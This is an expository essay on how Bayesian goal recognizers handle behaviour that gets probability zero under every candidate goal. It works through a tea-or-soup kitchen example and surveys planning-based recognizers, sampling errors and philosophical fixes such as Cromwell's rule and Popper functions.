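# Zero probability for unexplained behaviour in Bayesian goal inference

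## How does an observer infer a goal from behaviour?

Goal recognition means watching what an agent does to work out what it is trying to achieve. The agent can be a person, a robot or software. The observer is usually a program, though psychologists use the same mathematics to describe how people infer one another's goals. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, lists crime detection, elder care and traffic monitoring among the uses.

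A Bayesian goal recognizer starts from a list of goals the agent might have and computes how probable each one is, given the behaviour so far. When the agent does something that fits none of these goals, many recognizers give that behaviour probability zero and can then no longer rank the goals.

### Tea or soup

An observer watches a person in a kitchen and thinks the person is making either tea or soup. Tea and soup are the candidate goals, the goals the observer considers as possible explanations. A plan is a sequence of actions that achieves a goal from the starting state, and the trajectory is the sequence of actions or states that the observer sees. At each step the person can take one of ten actions, including filling the kettle, chopping an onion and watering a plant.

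For each goal the observer keeps what Pereira calls a plan library, a fixed stock of plans that somebody wrote down in advance. No plan in this library contains an idle step. (That will matter. Someone who breaks off to water a plant can still end up with a cup of tea, so on the broadest definition even the interrupted sequence is a plan for tea. The library leaves it out.)

Before the person acts, the observer gives each goal a prior probability, here 0.5 for tea and 0.5 for soup. The two goals and their priors make up the observer's hypothesis set, which is everything the observer treats as a possible explanation. Then the person fills the kettle. Every tea plan in the library begins that way, so the action has probability 1 if the goal is tea. Soup can begin in four equally probable ways, and filling the kettle to boil water for stock is one of them, so the action has probability 0.25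 if the goal is soup. These two numbers are likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of the observed trajectory if a given hypothesis is true, not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

Bayes' rule gets from one to the other. For a candidate goal $g$ and an observed trajectory $o$,

$$P(g \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(o \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the candidate goals. For tea the numerator is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, for soup it is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and the denominator is their total, 0.625. Dividing gives tea 0.8 and soup 0.2. These are the posterior probabilities, the observer's probabilities after taking the kettle into account.

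Dividing by the total is called normalization. It makes the posteriors add up to one, but it requires a total that is not zero. Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, states the theorem on the condition that none of the relevant probabilities is 0. Here the total is 0.625, so the division is possible.

### Inverse planning

The likelihoods in the kitchen example came from a small invented library of plans. In most settings nobody can write down every plan for every goal, so the likelihoods need another source. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) derives them from a model of how agents plan. The idea comes from vision research, which often describes seeing as inverse graphics. Graphics turns a scene into an image, and the visual system works back from the image to the scene. Similarly, planning turns a goal into actions. The observer computes how an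 agent with each candidate goal would probably act, then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the observed actions to the goal.

Real agents do not always take the best route, and the planning model has to leave room for worse ones. Baker and colleagues did this with the softmax rule, which makes an action more probable the cheaper the route it belongs to. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, write the rule in terms of costs:

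$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, C_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta\, C_g(s,a')}}$$

Here $C_g(s,a)$ is the estimated cost of the lowest-cost route to goal $g$ that starts from state $s$ with action $a$, and the sum runs over all actions available in $s$. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the agent is assumed to prefer lower-cost plans. Suppose an agent can turn left on a route that costs 4 or right on a route that costs 6. With β = 0 the agent has no preference, and each turn has probability 0.5. With β = 1 the left turn has probability 0.88, and with β = 3 it has probability 0.998.

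The softmax rule gives the probability of one step. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) multiplied the probabilities of the steps to get the probability of a whole trajectory. One step with probability zero therefore gives the whole trajectory probability zero, however well the other steps fit. The softmax rule never produces an exact zero as long as β and the costs are finite, but a plan library often does.

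The 2009 paper tested the idea on people. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched a small circle move across a 17-by-9 grid containing a wall and three goals marked A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings were consistent with the circle planning its route. When the wall had a gap and the circle went around the wall anyway, people thought B less likely than when the wall was solid, because a circle heading for B would have gone through the gap.

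Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. In the simplest, the agent had one fixed goal and every detour was noise; its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.82. A model in which the agent could switch goals partway reached 0.97, and one in which it could have a subgoal on the way reached 0.93. But a heuristic based only on which goal the latest move pointed towards reached 0.96, so predicting people's ratings on most of these paths hardly requires a theory of planning. The best model outperformed the heuristic mainly on a few trials in which the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not.

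The third experiment is better evidence. People saw one or more complete paths and predicted how the same agent would travel from a new starting point. The subgoal model's correlation with their predictions was 0.96, compared with 0.54 for both the heuristic and the goal-switching model, and −0.03 for the model with one fixed goal. So inverse planning describes these judgments well when the model allows the agent the right kinds of goal, but can fail completely otherwise.

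The method is now used beyond maze experiments. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a large language model in place of the planner. The model generates plausible human actions under each candidate goal and compares them with what the human did. This comparison gives a probability for each goal, which the robot uses to plan its own actions.

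### The closed-set assumption

In the first maze experiment, the models allowed only three final goals, the three letters on the screen. The instructions told participants that the circle was a member of an intelligent alien species on its way to a goal. Nobody had to consider whether it was heading for an unmarked square or for nowhere in particular. The design is reasonable for studying which goal people infer, but it assumes that there is a goal and that the observer has thought of it.

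The closed-set assumption is that the true goal is on the observer's list. It is standard, and openly stated, in the planning-based work that follows Ramírez and Geffner. Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, remark that their definition of the task "bakes" it in. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, include it in their problem statement and also exclude noisy observations, so every action the observer sees belongs to the agent's plan. When they tested language models as recognizers, they required a score for each candidate goal, with the scores summing to one, so a model that followed the format could not answer "none of these".

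*Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) defines the candidate goals as exhaustive and mutually exclusive, meaning that the agent has exactly one of them. The paper uses this assumption when it applies Bayes' rule, where the denominator is a sum over the listed goals. Dividing by that sum makes the probabilities of the listed goals add up to one, as they should if the list is exhaustive, but it does so even when the agent's actual goal is missing from the list.

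In the kitchen example, the posteriors don't show whether either goal explains the behaviour well or whether a goal is missing from the list. Suppose the person filled the kettle in a very peculiar way, so that both likelihoods were a thousand times smaller, 0.001 for tea and 0.00025 for soup. The posteriors would still be 0.8 and 0.2, because with the priors fixed they depend only on the ratio of the likelihoods. Suppose instead that the observer had also considered a hot-water bottle, with a prior of one third for each goal and a likelihood of 1 for filling the kettle under the new one. The posterior would then fall from 0.8 to 0.44 for tea and from 0.2 to 0.11 for soup, and would be 0.44 for the hot-water bottle, although the person's behaviour is the same. Leaving the hot-water bottle off the list was equivalent to giving it a prior of zero.

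Some recognizers also normalize over the goals when they compute the likelihoods. In the softmax rule above, the probabilities of the different actions sum to one under each goal, so a strange action can be improbable under every goal, and an observer who checks the likelihoods before normalizing will notice. Nageris and colleagues instead measure how far the observed behaviour lies from the behaviour they expect under each goal, and convert these distances into likelihoods by comparing the goals. With the simplest version of that conversion, distances of 0 and 1 give likelihoods of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do distances of 50 and 51, so the recognizer would be just as confident when the behaviour looks nothing like what it expects under either goal. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) likewise scores how rational the observed actions are for each goal and then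 normalizes across the candidate goals.

A longer list of possible goals helps, but it can still leave out the agent's actual goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that earlier models, including the 2009 one, assume a small and fixed set of goals. In their own experiment, the agent stacked lettered blocks, and its goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell. Their exact Bayesian model included between 145 and 807 possible words, depending on the blocks. It still assigned all of its probability to words, so it would infer that someone stacking the blocks to see how high they would go was trying to spell a word.

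### Then the person waters the plant

A likelihood of zero is not in itself a problem. Suppose the person in the kitchen had started by chopping an onion. No plan for tea in the library contains that action, so its likelihood under tea is 0. Under soup it is one of four possible first actions, with likelihood 0.25. The numerators are 0 and 0.125, the total is 0.125, and the posterior is 0 for tea and 1 for soup. The observer is now certain of soup, even though only one soup-maker in four would have started that way, because the list of goals is closed and tea was the only alternative.

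After the person fills the kettle, the observer assigns a probability of 0.8 to tea and 0.2 to soup. The person then waters the plant, an action that is not in any plan for tea or soup. The observer follows the zero-probability convention, the rule that a trajectory has likelihood zero under a goal when no plan for that goal produces it. The likelihood of the two actions together is therefore 1 × 0 = 0 under tea and 0.25 × 0 = 0 under soup. A trajectory like this one, which no plan for any candidate goal produces, is called an unexplained trajectory.

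Both numerators in Bayes' rule are now 0, and so is their total. Applying the rule therefore means dividing zero by zero, which is undefined, so the observer has no posterior for either goal. In the onion case, the observer could eliminate tea because soup took up its probability. The observer cannot eliminate both goals here, because their posteriors must sum to one and the hypothesis set has no third goal to take up the probability.

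Under the definition that Gusmão and colleagues use, the two likelihoods could not both be 0, because the agent's goal is on the list and every observed action comes from its plan. So at least one of the observer's assumptions is false, but the observer cannot tell which from the zeros. Both likelihoods would be 0 under any of three explanations. The person may be making tea and have noticed on the way that the plant was drooping. They may have filled the kettle only to water the plant. Or they may be pottering about with no particular aim while they wait for a phone call.

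## Where do zero probabilities come from?

In the kitchen example, the zeros came from a plan library in which no plan included watering a plant. Recognizers that compute plans instead of taking them from a library also produce zeros. Some of these zeros follow from the model's assumptions about agents, while others appear only because a program ran out of time or drew too few samples.

### Keeping only the goals with a perfect plan

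In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the plan library with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal. The observer only has to describe what each action requires and what it changes. A plan contains the observations if all the observed actions occur in it in the same order, possibly with unobserved actions in between. The method keeps a candidate goal if at least one optimal plan for it, meaning a plan with the lowest possible cost, contains the observations, and discards all other goals.

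In one of their examples, an agent stacks six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The cheapest plan for each word costs 14. When the plan must also contain the observed moves, the cheapest plan for "tray" still costs 14, but the plans for the other two words cost more, so the method returns "tray" alone.

An agent could still make the observed moves, then take the blocks apart and spell "year". The method excludes "year" because it assumes a perfectly rational agent, who would never exceed the minimum of 14. It outputs a set of goals without probabilities, but excluding a goal has the same effect as giving it a likelihood of zero. Ramírez and Geffner describe filtering the goals instead of weighting them as a critical aspect of the model.

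The filter can also exclude every goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2010) describe an example called the Noisy Walk in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*. An agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of an 11-by-11 grid and heads for one of six goals, A to F. A horizontal or vertical move costs 1 and a diagonal move costs √2. The agent ends up at E, but its path is somewhat longer than necessary, and no optimal plan for any of the six goals contains it. The 2009 method therefore excludes all six, including E.

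### Only plans count

The 2010 paper gives each goal a probability instead of keeping or rejecting it. It starts from a sum over all possible action sequences π:

$$P(o \mid g) = \sum_{\pi} P(o \mid \pi)\,P(\pi \mid g)$$

The factor $P(\pi \mid g)$ is the probability that an agent with goal $g$ carries out the sequence π. Ramírez and Geffner set it to 0 whenever π is not a plan for $g$. The factor $P(o \mid \pi)$ is 1 if π contains the observations and 0 otherwise.

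A term in this sum is positive only if π is a plan for $g$ that contains the observations, so $g$ can have a positive likelihood only if at least one of its plans contains them. The converse also holds if every plan for $g$ has some positive probability, however small, because no term is negative and so one positive term makes the whole sum positive.

Bayes' rule carries the condition over to the posterior. If at least one goal on the list has a positive prior and a positive likelihood, the division is possible, and each goal with a positive prior keeps a positive posterior exactly when some plan for it contains the observations. (Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, prove a version of this for plans built up from nested tasks.)

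If $P(\pi \mid g)$ is 0 for everything except plans, an agent with a goal always achieves it in the end. If $P(o \mid \pi)$ is 0 whenever π lacks an observed action, the observer never sees an action that did not happen. The observer may still miss actions, since a plan can contain actions that were not observed, but a single false sensor report can reduce the likelihood of every goal to zero.

A plan here is any sequence of possible actions that achieves the goal, however wasteful. The interrupted tea-making that was missing from the kitchen library therefore counts as a plan, and the likelihood of the tea goal is no longer zero.

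### Costly behaviour and impossible behaviour

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all plans in a realistic problem, because there are too many of them, often infinitely many. Ramírez and Geffner therefore use a shortcut. They assume that the probability of a plan falls exponentially with its cost, as in the softmax rule, and that the cheapest plan dominates the sum. This leaves two costs to compute for each goal. One is $c(g,o)$, the cost of the cheapest plan for $g$ that contains the observations. The other is $c(g,\neg o)$, the cost of the cheapest plan for $g$ that does not. The likelihoods are then

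$$P(o \mid g) = \alpha\, e^{-\beta\, c(g,o)}, \qquad P(\neg o \mid g) = \alpha\, e^{-\beta\, c(g,\neg o)}$$

where α is a constant that makes the two add up to 1. Solving for α gives

$$P(o \mid g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = c(g,o) - c(g,\neg o)$$

So Δ is the extra cost of doing what the agent did, compared with the cheapest way of reaching the goal without doing it.

In the Noisy Walk, after six steps, the shortest path to A that contains the walk so far has length 7 + 3√2 (about 11.24), and the shortest that does not contain it has length 1 + 5√2 (about 8.07). The difference is 3.17, so with β = 1 the likelihood is 1/(1 + e^3.17) = 0.04. For C the difference is 2(√2 − 1), or 0.83, which gives a likelihood of 0.30. If the priors are equal, C is about 7.5 times as probable as A. With β = 3, which assumes a more efficient agent, the likelihoods are about 0.00007 for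 A and 0.08 for C. Both are positive, so the observer can still compare the goals.

The same formula shows how severe the 2009 filter was. A goal passes exactly when Δ ≤ 0, meaning that complying with the observations costs no more than not complying. For any positive β, this is equivalent to a likelihood of at least 0.5, so the filter in effect rounds every lower likelihood, including both 0.30 and 0.04, down to zero.

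In the kitchen, suppose that every action has a cost of 1, that β = 1 and that the four ways of starting soup lead to plans of equal cost. Watering the plant adds one action to a plan for either tea or soup, so Δ is 1 and the likelihood is 0.27 for each goal. The observer has a posterior again, but it is 0.5 for each goal, so the kettle no longer counts in favour of tea. The shortcut causes this loss. The full sum would have kept the earlier posterior of 0.8 for tea and 0.2 for soup, provided that watering the plant was equally probable under both goals.

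The shortcut had already given soup too high a likelihood before the watering. Only one of the four kinds of soup starts with the kettle, so the likelihood of the kettle under soup should be 0.25. But the lowest-cost soup plan with the kettle costs as much as the lowest-cost one without it, so Δ is 0 and the formula gives 0.5. Ramírez and Geffner mention this case, where one of four plans with the same low cost fits the observations, as a consequence of not adding up the probabilities of different plans. They consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more probable than high-cost ones and the best plans are unique or differ in cost.

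If no plan for a goal contains the observations, the natural convention is to treat the cost $c(g,o)$ as infinite. Δ is then infinite too, and the likelihood is 1/(1 + ∞) = 0 for every positive β, however sloppy we assume the agent to be. The softmax rule gives inefficient behaviour a positive likelihood only if the agent can still reach the goal. No zeros appear in the Noisy Walk because an agent on an open grid can always turn round and walk to any goal.

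Suppose instead that the person in the kitchen switches on the kettle and blows the fuse. There is no spare, so neither the kettle nor the cooker will work again. No continuation leads to tea or soup, so both likelihoods are zero. Yet someone who wanted tea could easily have done this by accident. The zero correctly reflects that the person can no longer make tea, but the observer's task is to infer what the person wanted.

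*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) identifies this weakness in a planning-based baseline. The paper notes that the baseline assumes every goal can be reached from the current state, so it cannot account for irreversible failures. It instead models agents who plan only a limited way ahead.

A goal may also have been impossible from the start. Then $c(g,o)$ and $c(g,\neg o)$ are both infinite, and their difference is undefined. According to *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024), most goal-recognition models rely on planners that do not handle unsolvable goals. The model in that paper uses a planner that can determine whether a goal is unsolvable, so it allows for an agent having a goal that no plan achieves.

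### When the planner stops looking

The zeros so far follow exactly from a model. A zero can also arise because a program fails to find a plan that exists. If the program records "no plan found" as an infinite cost, the formula gives a likelihood of zero, even when the search was only too slow.

In *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning*, Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2018) measured how often a planner fails in this way. Their recognizer uses a hierarchical task network (HTN), a model that breaks large tasks, such as cooking a meal, into smaller ones until only single actions remain. A goal explains the observations only if some way of breaking it down produces a plan that contains them. The planner chooses a goal and a plan in the same search, so when the search fails, the observer gets no goal.

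With a limit of ten minutes, the planner solved 99% of the problems in a cooking domain and 84% in a disaster-management domain called Monroe. After the researchers deleted a fifth of the observations at random, it solved 85% in the cooking domain and 61% in Monroe, even though they had raised the limit for Monroe to fifteen minutes and left out one troublesome type of goal.

When the recognizer allows for missed actions, a plan that fits a set of observations still fits after some of them are deleted. In the cooking domain, the researchers used another planner to generate the observed behaviour from the same kind of hierarchical model, so an explanation existed. The failures there are therefore evidence about the search rather than the cook's behaviour.

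More time would settle many such cases, but not necessarily all. In a model with finitely many states, a program can in principle check every state the agent could reach and prove that no plan exists. But Höller and colleagues note that recognition with unrestricted hierarchical models is undecidable, so no program can give the right answer in every case. Monroe has none of the known properties that would make the problem decidable.

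Fast approximations can wrongly exclude goals even when they don't run out of time. In their 2009 experiments, Ramírez and Geffner compared the exact filter with two quicker methods. One of these uses a simplified version of the problem to estimate which goals account for the most observations, without searching for a plan. On block-stacking problems with 10% of the actions observed, it took about a third of a second, compared with about 20 minutes for the exact method. But the goals it wrongly excluded made up 16.8% of all the goals kept by either that method or the exact one. With every action observed, the figure was 1.1%.

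The quick methods have an advantage over the exact filter because they always return at least one goal, even for behaviour like the Noisy Walk. They do this by keeping whichever goals account for the most observations.

Inaccurate costs can distort the inference without producing a zero. In the 2010 experiments, also on block-stacking with 10% of the actions observed, the true goal was among the most probable goals in every problem when an optimal planner supplied the costs, but in none when the planner stopped at the first plan it found. A planner that overestimates the cost of complying with the observations makes the true goal look like a bad explanation of them.

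### When every sample misses

Some recognizers estimate likelihoods by simulation. They generate many paths that an agent with a given goal might take and count how many agree with the observation. If none do, the estimate is exactly zero.

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, studied a task where zero probabilities are common. The observer sees a single snapshot of the agent partway through its journey and has to infer the goal without knowing where the agent started. Under their model, a path that misses the observed state contributes zero to the likelihood. A path that passes through it contributes one divided by the path's length, because the snapshot could have come from any point along the path.

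An earlier method, by Lopez-Brau and colleagues, simulated complete paths from a possible starting point to the goal and averaged their contributions to estimate the likelihood. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs is correct, but a single run can still return zero. Suppose that one path in a thousand passes through the observed state. Ten simulated paths will all miss it with probability 0.99, and a thousand with probability 0.37. If this happens for every candidate goal, the observer again divides zero by zero, even though every true likelihood is positive.

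Chandra and colleagues instead begin at the observed state. They simulate forwards to the goal and backwards to where the agent might have come from, so every path passes through the observed state. They then weight each path to correct for how it was generated. A backward path can still end somewhere the agent could not have started, so the method can also store paths simulated from real starting points and connect the backward path to one of them.

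Lopez-Brau and colleagues reported using more than 300,000 samples per goal on a 7-by-7 grid, while the new method gave comparable results with 10. That ratio of 30,000 somewhat exaggerates the practical difference on this grid, because the older method also came close to a much more thorough estimate with 10 samples. Chandra and colleagues measured the total variation distance between each method's posterior and that estimate. This distance is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It was 0.063 for the older method and 0.026 for the new one.

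The difference is much larger in a harder task, where an agent stacks six lettered blocks to spell a word but has to leave before finishing, and the observer sees only the stacks left behind. Even 1,000 samples from the older method sometimes contained no path that matched those stacks. With 10 samples, the older method's distance from the thorough estimate was 0.985, compared with 0.358 for the new method. That estimate came from the new method with 1,000 samples, which may favour the new method, but the older method did not converge on this task even with 10,000. Finding matching paths removes the spurious zeros, but an error of 0.358 is still considerable, so 10 samples are too few for an accurate posterior.

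### Telling a belief from an artefact

A zero comes from the model's assumptions if it would remain after unlimited computation. The 2009 filter would exclude "year" however fast the computer, because the model assumes that agents never take detours, and removing the zero requires changing that assumption. If more time or more samples would remove a zero, it is an artefact of the computation, and the assumptions about the agent may be fine.

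A zero from simulation is stronger evidence of a low probability when it comes from more samples. If a quarter of all paths passed through the observed state, ten samples would still all miss it about 6% of the time, so ten misses rule out very little. A thousand misses are good evidence that fewer than about one path in 300 passes through that state, but not that none does. A planner's timeout gives no such bound. As Zhang and colleagues remark, a timeout does not imply that no plan exists, so the observer should treat the likelihood as unknown.

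In some methods, a zero probability from a limited sample becomes an assumption about the agent. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) uses goal recognition to help a planner search. The planner treats each partial path as observed behaviour, estimates the probability that it is heading for the goal, and explores the most promising paths first. In the theoretical version of the method, the observer knows a sample of complete trajectories, some of which reach the goal. The probability that a partial path is heading for the goal is the total weight of the sampled trajectories that begin with it and reach the goal, divided by the total weight of all sampled trajectories that begin with it.

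Suppose the sample contains ten trajectories of equal weight. If three of them begin with a certain path and none of the three reaches the goal, the probability is 0/3 = 0. If none of the ten begins with that path, the probability is 0/0, which is undefined. Rosa and colleagues set it to 0 as well, which they say reflects an observer who "assumes unknown trajectories are not goal directed". A 0 in the output can therefore mean either that every sampled trajectory beginning with the path missed the goal or that no sampled trajectory began with it.

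A planner uses the convention to decide where to search first, and a wrong zero wastes search time or makes it miss a plan. Even so, Rosa and colleagues limit a similar effect in the version they tested. That version uses 100 sampled solutions to a simplified problem to estimate which facts are likely to become true on the way to the goal. If a fact observed on a path appears in none of those solutions, it would heavily penalize every continuation of that path. The program therefore counts only the facts observed since the search last made measurable progress towards the goal.

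The zero in the kitchen library is harder to classify, because the library's author may have believed that nobody making tea stops to water a plant, or may never have thought about plants. More computation would not remove the zero in either case, because the program has already checked every plan in the library. Only the author could say whether the zero was meant as a belief about people who make tea.

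## What should an observer believe after seeing something it gave probability zero?

The plan library gave "fill the kettle, then water the plant" probability zero under both goals, tea and soup. The observer has now seen the person do this and must still decide what to believe about the goal, whether the library's author intended those zeros or never thought about plants.

### Four ways to go on

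Bayes' rule comes from an equation that holds for any goal $g$ and any observed trajectory $o$:

$$P(g \mid o)\,P(o) = P(o \mid g)\,P(g)$$

Normally, dividing both sides by $P(o)$ gives the posterior. Here $P(o)$ and the right-hand side are both 0, so the equation becomes $x$ × 0 = 0, where $x$ is the posterior of tea. Every number from 0 to 1 satisfies this, so the equation doesn't favour any answer, including an even split.

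Waiting for more evidence doesn't help, because a single step with probability zero keeps the probability of the whole trajectory at zero. The person could put a teabag in a mug and pour hot water over it, and the posterior probability that their goal is tea would still be 0/0.

The recognizer needs an extra rule to continue. Suppose a kitchen robot receives the recognizer's output and fetches the teabags once the probability of tea is at least 0.75.

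| Rule | Tea | Soup | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the prior | 0.5 | 0.5 | Waits |
| Keep the last posterior | 0.8 | 0.2 | Fetches the teabags |
| Report failure | none | none | Has no probability to act on |
| Declare that there is no goal | 0 | 0 | Stops trying to help |

None of these responses follows from Bayes' rule. Returning to the prior discards the evidence of the kettle along with the watering. Keeping the last posterior amounts to assuming that a tea-maker and a soup-maker are equally likely to stop and water a plant. Certain noise models lead to one or the other of these two responses. Reporting failure is safe, but it leaves out that the observer had good reason to favour tea a minute ago. Declaring that there is no goal adds a hypothesis that was not in the original set, and this needs a separate argument.

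Returning to the prior is also ambiguous because, as Lindley (2000) writes in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, "Today's posterior is tomorrow's prior". Just before the watering, the observer's probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, so returning to those means keeping the last posterior. If the observer instead goes back to 0.5 and 0.5 and continues from there, the order of events matters. Seeing the kettle and then the plant gives tea a probability of 0.5, while seeing the plant first gives it 0.8. It is hard to see why the order should make that difference, and keeping the last posterior gives 0.8 either way.

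### Never assigning zero

Perhaps the observer should never have used a zero. Under the principle philosophers call regularity, a rational person gives probability zero only to what is impossible. Statisticians know a version of it as Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Lindley presents the rule as an optional strengthening of the first law of probability. With this strengthening, the probability of A given B may be 1 only if A follows logically from B, so it may be 0 only if B logically rules A out. In the standard example, a person who gives zero probability to the moon being made of green cheese will still not believe it when astronauts bring back samples of the cheese.

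Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, thinks a rational person may give probability zero to Clinton being the number 17, even though this is not a logical contradiction. He considers regularity most plausible as a principle about live possibilities, roughly those that a person is not certain are false. The kitchen observer violates even this version, because the library gives probability zero to watering the plant, which the observer believes is one of the ten actions the person can take at each step. Hájek adds that a person can also be irregular by assigning a live possibility no probability, not even zero. That may better describe an author who never thought about plants.

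Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, examines four arguments for regularity and rejects them all. Two of the arguments are about learning. The first is that someone who gives an event probability zero cannot update on it by the usual rule, which is the observer's problem with the watering. The second is that someone who gives a hypothesis probability zero will never come to believe it, whatever evidence of positive probability they see. In a recognizer, the first problem comes from the likelihoods and the second from the prior. A small positive likelihood for watering the plant would remove the 0/0, but the hot-water bottle would still have a prior of zero because it isn't on the list.

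Another argument concerns betting. If the observer gives the watering probability zero, then giving away a ticket that pays $1 if it happens seems fair, even though the observer can only lose by it. Easwaran replies that a bet with an expected value of exactly zero need not be fair. The observer can refuse to give the ticket away because doing so might lose money and cannot gain any. He answers both arguments about learning by changing the definition of conditional probability so that one can learn something that had probability zero.

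Suppose the observer accepts regularity anyway and replaces the zeros with small numbers. If watering the plant at this point has probability 0.001 under both tea and soup, the posterior for tea stays at 0.8. If it has probability 0.001 under tea and 0.01 under soup, the numerators are 0.5 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.0005 and 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.00125, and the posterior for tea drops to 0.29. Regularity therefore guarantees a defined posterior, but its value depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities that nobody has measured. I think this is the practical difficulty with Cromwell's rule in goal recognition, and it has little to do with the objections philosophers usually raise.

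Those objections come from infinite sets of outcomes. If a dart lands at random on the line from 0 to 1, the probability that it hits exactly ½ is smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. No positive real number is that small, so the probability has to be zero, yet the dart could land there. The philosopher David Lewis proposed using infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Hájek compares what followed to an arms race, in which opponents of regularity can enrich the set of places where the dart can land whenever its defenders enrich the set of numbers. He cites a proof that the opponents can always win for theories built like the standard one. Hofweber (2014) disputes this in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, arguing that the numbers can be chosen to suit the set of events and that a regular measure then exists for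 a set of any size.

This problem doesn't arise for a recognizer with ten actions and finite plans. Although there are infinitely many finite action sequences, each can have a positive probability if longer sequences get less and less. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, points out that endless coin tosses and continuous spinners don't come up in scientific practice, and argues that ordinary probabilities can handle the cases that do if one chooses a measure that is regular enough.

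Continuous measurements do raise this issue for recognizers, but usually in a harmless form. Suppose a camera tracks the person's hand, which stops 31.4 cm along the worktop. The probability of that exact point is zero under both tea and soup. But the probability of stopping within a centimetre of it might be 0.02 under tea and 0.005 under soup, and within a millimetre, 0.002 and 0.0005. The ratio stays at four to one as the interval shrinks, so the observer can use it. Andrei Kolmogorov, who founded the modern theory of probability, took this approach, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that different ways of closing in on the same event can give different limits. The zeros in the plan library have no such ratio behind them, because the library allows no slightly broader version of watering the plant.

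### Deciding in advance what to believe

The standard definition of conditional probability is a ratio, $P(A \mid B) = P(A \cap B)/P(B)$, which is undefined when $P(B)$ is zero. Hájek thinks this is a defect in the definition. If a dart lands at a random point between 0 and 1, the probability that it hit ½, given that it hit ½, should be 1, but the ratio is undefined because hitting ½ has probability zero. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, he argues that every assignment of probabilities has problem cases like this, and that conditional probability should therefore be the basic notion.

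Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi had already worked out how to do this. A Popper function gives a number $P(A \mid B)$ directly to each pair of propositions. It has to meet two conditions. For each consistent $B$, the numbers $P(\cdot \mid B)$ obey the ordinary laws of probability, with $P(B \mid B) = 1$. And whenever $B$ and $C$ are consistent with each other,

$$P(A \cap B \mid C) = P(A \mid B \cap C)\,P(B \mid C)$$

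If $P(B \mid C)$ is positive, dividing this equation by it gives the usual ratio for $P(A \mid B \cap C)$. If it is zero, both sides are zero and the equation does not determine $P(A \mid B \cap C)$.

In the kitchen example, the observer would write down in advance that tea has probability 0.8 given the kettle and, separately, perhaps 0.6 given both the kettle and the watering. The 0.6 is a judgment about people who do both, and it doesn't come from the library. After that, ordinary updating works again. Suppose the person now takes down a mug, and the observer thinks someone who has just watered the plant would do this with probability 0.5 if making tea and 0.1 if making soup. The numerators in Bayes' rule are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for tea and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for soup, so the probability of tea rises to 0.3 / 0.34 ≈ 0.88.

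An entry of 0.5 or 0.8 would have been just as coherent as 0.6. *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities* (Pruss, 2015) shows that one can take the ordinary part of one Popper function, attach the part of another that deals with zero-probability events, and get a legitimate Popper function. Two observers could therefore agree about everything up to the watering and then disagree completely. Popper functions let an observer have beliefs after the surprise, but the observer has to supply those beliefs.

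(The wider philosophical debate is still open. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, shows that several claims that philosophers have used to do without regularity conflict with a plausible claim about a lottery over all the whole numbers. The kitchen has no infinite lotteries, so a recognizer can ignore this.)

Lexicographic probabilities give more structure to the observer's fallback beliefs. The economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel represented a person's beliefs by a sequence of probability distributions, $\mu_0, \mu_1, \mu_2, \ldots$, in order of priority. Halpern (2018) describes one interpretation in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, where $\mu_0$ belongs to the person's main hypothesis about how the world works and $\mu_1$ belongs to the hypothesis they would turn to if events refuted the first. To update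 on an event, the person deletes every distribution that gives the event probability zero and conditions the rest on it.

Let $\mu_0$ be the plan library. The observer also needs $\mu_1$, a theory of how people interrupt their cooking. Someone making tea has nothing to do while the kettle boils, but someone making soup has onions to chop, so suppose the probability of watering the plant after filling the kettle is 0.2 for tea and 0.05 for soup. While the person's actions fit the library, the observer relies on $\mu_0$ and uses $\mu_1$ only to break ties. Watering the plant has probability zero under $\mu_0$, so the observer switches to $\mu_1$. The numerators in Bayes' rule are then 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1 for tea and 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.00625 for soup, which gives tea a posterior of 0.94. The watering now counts as evidence for tea, which it could not do under any of the four rules in the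 table.

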